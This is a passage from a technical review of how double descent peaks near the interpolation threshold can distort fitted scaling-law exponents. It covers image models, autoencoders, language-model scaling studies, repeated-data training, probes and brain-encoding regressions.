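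Urfin and colleagues do not expect this count to hold in general. The noisy copies of one image are strongly correlated, so their equations are not independent. A convolutional network also applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its parameter count need not equal its degrees of freedom. They tested only one dataset.

The shape of the curve also differs from that in ordinary regression. In the random-features model, the test loss starts to rise near p = n for any m, but does not peak until p = nm. It then falls, but for m above 1 it can settle above its first minimum. Larger models more closely reproduce the solution that is best for the training images, which memorises them. For both kinds of model, the final test loss is higher when the added noise is weaker.

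These results imply that, with p fixed, the random-features model's test error peaks at n = p/m, falls until n is about p, and then levels off because p limits it. For p = 8,000 and m = 8, the whole decline falls between 1,000 and 8,000 images. That range extends to only eight times the threshold, whereas linear regression needed a factor of 21 to bring the local exponent within 5% of its true value. The peak's effect would therefore be hard to separate from a slope measured in this range.

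In ordinary training, the peak is almost out of reach. Each pass through the data draws new noise, so m, the number of noise draws per image, is roughly the number of passes, about 2,000 for a standard model on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, and multiplying these three figures puts the threshold near 300 billion parameters. As m goes to infinity, the peak disappears, but the earlier rise in the loss remains.

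Training time also affects the threshold. The U-Nets showed a peak only after long training, and further training moved it to narrower networks. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each network at its lowest test loss, the loss fell steadily with size, with no peak. A separate measure of image quality still had a peak for these early-stopped networks.

### A sparse autoencoder that never fits its data exactly

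*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained very small autoencoders, which compress their input and then try to reconstruct it, on artificial inputs in which nearly all features are zero. According to Anthropic's summary, the models stored individual data points when the dataset was small and features when it was large, with double descent in between. *More findings on memorization and double descent* replicated the double descent peak with 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and confirmed that the learning-rate schedule affects the result.

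In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the 1,000-feature version at 22 training sizes from 3 to 40,000, with five random starts at each. Each feature was non-zero with probability 0.01, and the network had to compress the input into two internal numbers. The test loss peaked at n = 500. The training loss there was not zero, so they do not equate the peak with exact interpolation.

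The network has 3,000 parameters, made up of 2,000 weights used for both compression and reconstruction and 1,000 constants. Setting n = p would place the peak at 3,000 samples, and counting all 1,000 outputs per sample would place it at 3, so neither count explains the peak at 500. This may be because ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, which makes a target of zero much easier to match than a specific positive value. Counting only the ten or so non-zero targets per sample gives n = 300, which is closer, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

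The peak coincided with a peak in a measure of how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its input. To compute this measure, Sun and colleagues average the products of the network's derivatives over test inputs and take the size of the resulting matrix. In linear regression, the measure equals the squared norm of the weights, which also peaks at n = p when the labels are noisy. In the autoencoder, the measure had a correlation of 0.98 with test loss over the whole sweep. The cause may still differ from that in linear regression, because the autoencoder's targets contain no noise, and minimum-norm regression on noiseless labels has no such peak.

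The second descent brought the network's test loss down to 0.9932 at n = 40,000, slightly worse than the 0.9924 from always predicting the average training example. An exponent fitted to this descent would describe the network's recovery from its peak loss, and would not be evidence that the network was learning more about the features.

### Locating the threshold in a nonlinear network

A network's parameters are not independent features. In a network with one output and no nonlinear activations, for example, multiplying the layers together gives a single weight for each of the d inputs, so extra layers add parameters without increasing the range of functions the network can represent. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that such a network has its threshold at n = d, however many parameters it has. With nonlinear activations, the threshold moves to roughly the total number of parameters. For CIFAR-10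 images, it was at slightly more samples than parameters, because structured data are easier to fit than random inputs.

The 2019 paper replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, which *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) describes as the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches a training error close to zero. The threshold is where this number equals n. For linear regression, the threshold is at n = p when the features are independent, and at n equal to their rank when some are redundant. Boopathy and Fiete estimated effective model complexity as the cube root of the parameter count.

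To measure the threshold, a researcher trains the same network on larger and larger datasets until the training error no longer gets close to zero. Everything else should match the planned sweep, including the labels, the optimiser and the number of training steps. Longer training can raise the effective complexity, and random labels usually lower it because they are harder to fit. A threshold measured on clean labels would therefore be in the wrong place for a sweep on noisy ones.

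The definition requires a cutoff for "close to zero", and different cutoffs can give different thresholds. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) calls the associated hypothesis informal. The hypothesis predicts that more complexity helps when the effective complexity is "sufficiently smaller" than n, but does not specify how much smaller, and that it may help or hurt when the two are about equal. It therefore does not give the width of the peak, which someone choosing a fitting window needs. This method might not find the autoencoder's peak at all, because the training loss there was not zero.

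*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measures complexity by effective dimensionality, the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. Among models that already fit their training data almost perfectly, this measure tracked test performance closely. It can help explain the second descent, but only once we know which models are past the threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures effective parameters separately on training and test inputs, and finds that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions on unseen data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) likewise cautions that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models.

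One network can have more than one threshold. In experiments by d'Ascoli and colleagues, the peak at n = d appeared early in training and the one near n = p appeared much later. Regularisation or averaging over several networks suppressed the later peak but not the earlier one. If the labels are very noisy, a regularised sweep can therefore have a peak near the input dimension even when it has none near the parameter count.

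The most direct check is to repeat a short sample sweep at several model sizes. A peak caused by limited capacity should move to larger n as the network grows, unless the added parameters are redundant, while the batch-size artefact in the tabular database would stay at the same n. Changing the batch size would move the artefact but should leave a capacity peak roughly where it was.

The estimate of the threshold does not need to be very precise. If a window for linear regression starts at 20 times the estimated threshold and the real threshold is twice the estimate, the local exponent at the lower end is only 11% too high. But the estimates from the cube-root rule and the raw parameter count differ by far more than a factor of two, so a window chosen with the cube-root rule could contain the threshold estimated from the raw parameter count.

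## Language-model scaling studies: why the peak is seldom seen, and whether it matters

A language model learns to predict each token of a text (a word or part of a word), so every token counts as a training example. By this count, the dataset sizes in the best-known early scaling study ranged from below n = p to above it, but the error curve had no peak. The training method kept the models from fitting the text exactly. Training that repeats a limited text many times comes closer to an exact fit, and a linear model fitted to a network's activations can easily fit its training data exactly.

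### Training past n = p without a peak

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 22 billion tokens of web text. Their parameter counts exclude vocabulary and position embeddings. For the data sweep, they trained one model of about 708 million parameters on subsets of 22 million to 22 billion tokens. The point where tokens equal parameters (n = p) is almost exactly in the middle of that range on a logarithmic axis.

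The test loss fell roughly as n^(−0.095). Without regularisation, the curve could have looked very different. In the dense latent-feature model of Maloney and colleagues, with a = 0.095, the error stops falling at n = ap/(1 + a), or 61 million tokens, then rises to a peak at 708 million. To measure so small an exponent to within 5%, a researcher would have to stay about 200 times below the threshold, but this sweep extends only about 30-fold on either side.

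Early stopping most likely explains why the peak did not appear. Kaplan and colleagues ended each run in the sweep once the test loss stopped falling, which also removes the peak in linear models. For a joint fit over n and p, they also used 10% dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's units at each step. They knew of the predicted peak, which some physicists call a "jamming transition", but reported that they did not observe it. They added that seeing it might require training for far longer than usual, without early stopping.

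The default run processed 131 billion tokens, or about six passes over the full text, so single-pass training cannot be why no peak was seen here. The joint fit failed for the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens and took only 40 updates per pass. The peak is unlikely to be the cause, because that dataset is about a thirtieth of the size at n = p. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such a tiny dataset may be a different regime, because overfitting begins very early in training.

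Even without a peak, the limited model size bends the curve. The joint fit has the form

loss = [(P/p)^0.74 + Q/n]^0.103,

with constants P = 6.4 × 10¹³ and Q = 1.8 × 10¹³. If the exponents for data and parameters were equal, this would have the same shape as the dense model's error with a tuned ridge penalty, (1/n + 1/p)^a. For the 708-million-parameter model, the formula gives a local exponent of 0.10 at 22 million tokens and only 0.016 at 22 billion. The data sweep gave an exponent of 0.095 and the joint fit 0.103. A limited model size would shift the first number in that direction, although the two fits used different sets of runs.

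Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, each on less than one pass through its text. Since every batch was new to the model, they could use the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the test loss. Training of this kind never repeats an example to remove the remaining error, so the model has no opportunity to fit the whole training set exactly.

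In one-pass training, each run is also roughly a sweep over sample size, because the loss after n tokens is the error of a model that has seen n examples. The match is imperfect, since the learning rate has not yet come down partway through a run, which raises the loss. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens passes n = p after 5% of its run, and a peak there would appear as a bump in the training curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that training curves follow a power law after an initial transient, with an exponent that hardly depends on model size.

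Some of the largest models of that period ended training close to n = p. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.07 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with the same compute, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and it performed much better. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted this difference from fits to smaller models, including a formula in which the loss falls steadily with both n and p, so a peak is not needed to explain it.

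### A peak after thousands of passes

Language models do show double descent when researchers train them for long enough on little text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) first trained small models on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however large the dataset. They then trained models on 64-token passages of deduplicated web text. The test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The loss peaked at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on model size.

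If a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, n = p is a reasonable estimate of the threshold for ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas give a loss of about 3.5 bits per token for a 708-million-parameter model with ample data, so a model with this capacity could memorise about one token per parameter. More predictable text has fewer bits per token, so its threshold is at a larger n.

Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 passages each, or about 20,000 passes over a dataset of 100,000 passages. They also note that one recent model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Ordinary pretraining is therefore far from the peak in both the number of passes and the ratio of n to p.

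### Repeated passes over limited text

Scarce data reduces both of these distances, because models get fewer unique tokens per parameter and more passes over them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reconsiders Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of 106 billion unique tokens. By its fitted law, 40 billion parameters and 12.75 passes would have been a better choice. That is 2.65 unique tokens per parameter, much closer to the threshold than Chinchilla's 20, though 13 passes are still far fewer than 20,000.

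In published experiments, heavy repetition of training data does harm, but it does not always produce a peak in the loss. According to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), early studies that mixed a small fraction of repeated samples into the training text observed double descent. Later studies that reused an entire dataset instead reported U-shaped curves, in which the loss falls and then rises as training continues.

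*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measures the harm from repeating data by fitting Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to one-pass runs, then using it to predict runs with repetition as if every repeated token were new. The actual loss exceeded the prediction, and each further pass added more to the excess than the last. This penalty was steeper for larger models and smaller datasets, and it grew more than proportionally with the ratio of model capacity to unique data. The same ratio determines where an interpolation threshold falls, so repetition probably brings models nearer to one. But the fitted penalty can only grow with this ratio, so it could not describe a second descent.

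A power law also failed under repetition in a test outside language. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained networks to predict the forces on atoms, using 100 passes over 1% of the available data. For networks without built-in symmetry, trained without augmented data, the best loss at each level of compute followed a power law in the early passes and then departed from it. A network with built-in symmetry kept the exponent it had in one-pass training. The paper attributes the failure to overfitting, which need not involve a peak at n = p.

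Repeating data can also bias a fitted exponent when there is no peak. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows, in theory for linear regression and in experiments with language models, that extra passes help more on larger datasets. Suppose every run in a sweep makes four passes over its data. If this is equivalent to having twice as much unique data for the smallest dataset, but four times as much for a dataset 100 times larger, the effective amount of data grows 200-fold instead of 100-fold, and the fitted exponent is about 15% too large.

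Fine-tuning with many passes can be on the other side of the threshold, where n is smaller than p. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many passes over a small set of long worked solutions with one pass over a larger set, using the same number of updates. Repetition could give the better model. One comparison used 200 samples and a 7-billion-parameter model. Even at 10,000 tokens per sample, n would be only 2 million, thousands of times smaller than p. Good results there do not rule out a peak at much larger n.

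### A data-constrained study that found no peak

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula that separates the number of unique examples n from the total number seen, T:

loss = E + (L₀ − E) h/(1 + h), with h = a/p^α + b/T^β + c p^γ/n^δ.

E is the floor and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms in h represent the effects of too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. For fixed n and unlimited training, as p grows, the loss falls to a minimum and then rises towards L₀. The formula is smooth, so it has no peak at the threshold and no second descent.

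The researchers trained networks on four tasks: recognising digits, classifying photographs, simulating fluid flow and predicting the text of simple children's stories (TinyStories). They made about 5,000 passes over the smallest TinyStories dataset. They saw no double descent on any of the tasks, and give two likely reasons. They recorded the best validation loss so far, and a narrow peak could fall between the sizes on their logarithmic grids.

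The first reason applies only to the digits task. For the other three tasks, Bryant and Liu recorded the final loss after lowering the learning rate, so their results would have included any late rise in the loss. All three used weight decay, and training on the photographs also used random crops and flips, so regularisation may have caused the effect they attribute to the choice of checkpoint.

Grid spacing is a weak explanation for the missing peak in the digits results. With ten outputs per image, the parameter count puts the threshold for two of the networks at 11,800 and 26,900 images, and the grid includes 10,000 and 31,600. At those distances from the threshold, the dense model's error is more than six times its baseline. Better explanations are that the study recorded the best loss and that the labels are nearly noise-free.

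For TinyStories, the spacing of the grid could hide the peak. The grid includes a model of 10.6 million parameters trained on 10 million tokens, almost exactly n = p. But the stories are very predictable, with a fitted floor equivalent to only 1.26 bits per token, so at 3.6 bits per parameter the model could memorise up to about 30 million tokens. The grid has no dataset size between 10 million and 100 million tokens. The model also made at most 250 passes over the 10 million tokens, which may be too few to fit them exactly.

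The absence of a peak is therefore weak evidence about unregularised models, but the accuracy of the fits is good evidence about models trained in the usual way. Bryant and Liu tested their formula by predicting held-out runs with the most compute or the most unique data. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. On Hoffmann and colleagues' data the typical error was below 1%, so a peak could have distorted the upper end of that grid only slightly. On TinyStories, the error for the highest-compute runs was about 18%, so a larger distortion could go undetected there.

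The refit also shows that a data exponent can be ambiguous even when no peak affects it. In one-pass training, n and T are equal, so the same improvement can be fitted as an effect of either more unique data or more updates. On Hoffmann and colleagues' grid, the 95% interval for β ran from 0.11 to 5.1. Predictions for other one-pass runs can still be accurate, but such an exponent is little help in predicting the effect of repeating data.

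A direct test would fix n, vary p in steps of about 10% around the threshold, train until the training loss is near zero and record the final loss. Bryant and Liu's experiments took about 206 GPU-hours in total, so this test should be feasible on small networks.

### Is the peak relevant in practice?

Maloney and colleagues write that double descent is "not really relevant" for properly regularised models that use their resources efficiently. In their analysis, each new sample allows a model to learn one more latent feature, which takes one more parameter to represent. With regularisation, the best policy is therefore to increase n and p equally. This keeps the model at the threshold, where error would peak without regularisation, so the argument depends on regularisation.

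The argument holds for exponents when n and p grow together, because the regularised error then still follows a power law with the right exponent. It doesn't cover a sweep with p fixed, where tuning can remove the peak but leave the fitted exponent too small. Maloney and colleagues caution that their result is for linear models on fixed features and may not apply to networks that learn their own features.

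*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* classes double descent as an "edge case", a surprising effect that is not prominent in practical deep learning. It suggests that regularisation, including early stopping, may explain why scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally do not show double descent. This explanation fits Kaplan and colleagues' study well, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, training for less than one pass over the data is enough to explain the absence by itself.

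These arguments are convincing for large-scale pretraining but have little bearing on linear models. Wilson, who also rejects the idea that double descent is mysterious, shows it in both a deep image classifier and a linear random-features model. The case for practical relevance is strongest for linear models fitted to fixed features, because people still use them, often with few samples, and the tabular evidence shows that standard software can produce a peak at its default settings.

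### Probes and brain-encoding models

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts some property of a text from a network's internal activations. The network stays fixed, so its activations are the probe's features, as in Levi's model of last-layer fine-tuning. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe on one layer has p = 4,096, regardless of the network's parameter count. A labelled dataset may contain a few hundred to tens of thousands of examples, so a sweep over sample size can easily cross n = p.

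Network widths are often powers of two, and so are the sample sizes in many sweeps. A grid of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 samples lands exactly on this threshold. For such probes, a doubling grid is therefore more likely to come within 10% of the threshold than the 30% chance estimated earlier.

The sides of the peak also distort the fitted exponent. For this probe, 8,192 to 32,768 samples is the range from 2p to 8p, where the linear theory gave a fitted exponent of 1.40 instead of 1. The distortion will often be smaller, because most probes are classifiers and many use a penalty.

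Brain-encoding models use a similar linear fit to predict recorded brain activity from a language model's activations on the text a person is hearing or reading. A scanner that takes one image every two seconds gives 1,800 samples per hour, or 9,000 in five hours. Because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, researchers often include activations from several earlier time points. With four time points, a network of width 768 gives 3,072 features and one of width 4,096 gives 16,384.

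Comparing larger and larger language models on the same recordings therefore increases p while n stays fixed, and in this example the two are equal at a width of 2,250. An unpenalised fit could make medium-sized models look like poor matches to the brain only because of their width. Researchers in this field usually use ridge regression with a tuned penalty, which should remove most of the peak but not all of the bend around it. Neighbouring time points also resemble each other, so the effective values of n and p are both smaller than the counts, and the peak may not occur where the counts are equal.

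These examples use typical sizes, not the results of particular studies, so they show that n = p can fall within an ordinary range but not that any published exponent for a probe or a brain-encoding model is wrong. To check for a problem, a researcher can repeat the sweep using only the 500 highest-variance directions of the features. That moves the threshold to n = 500, and a bump or steep section caused by the peak should move with it. The two sweeps may have different exponents even when neither is near a peak, because the discarded directions may carry some of the signal.
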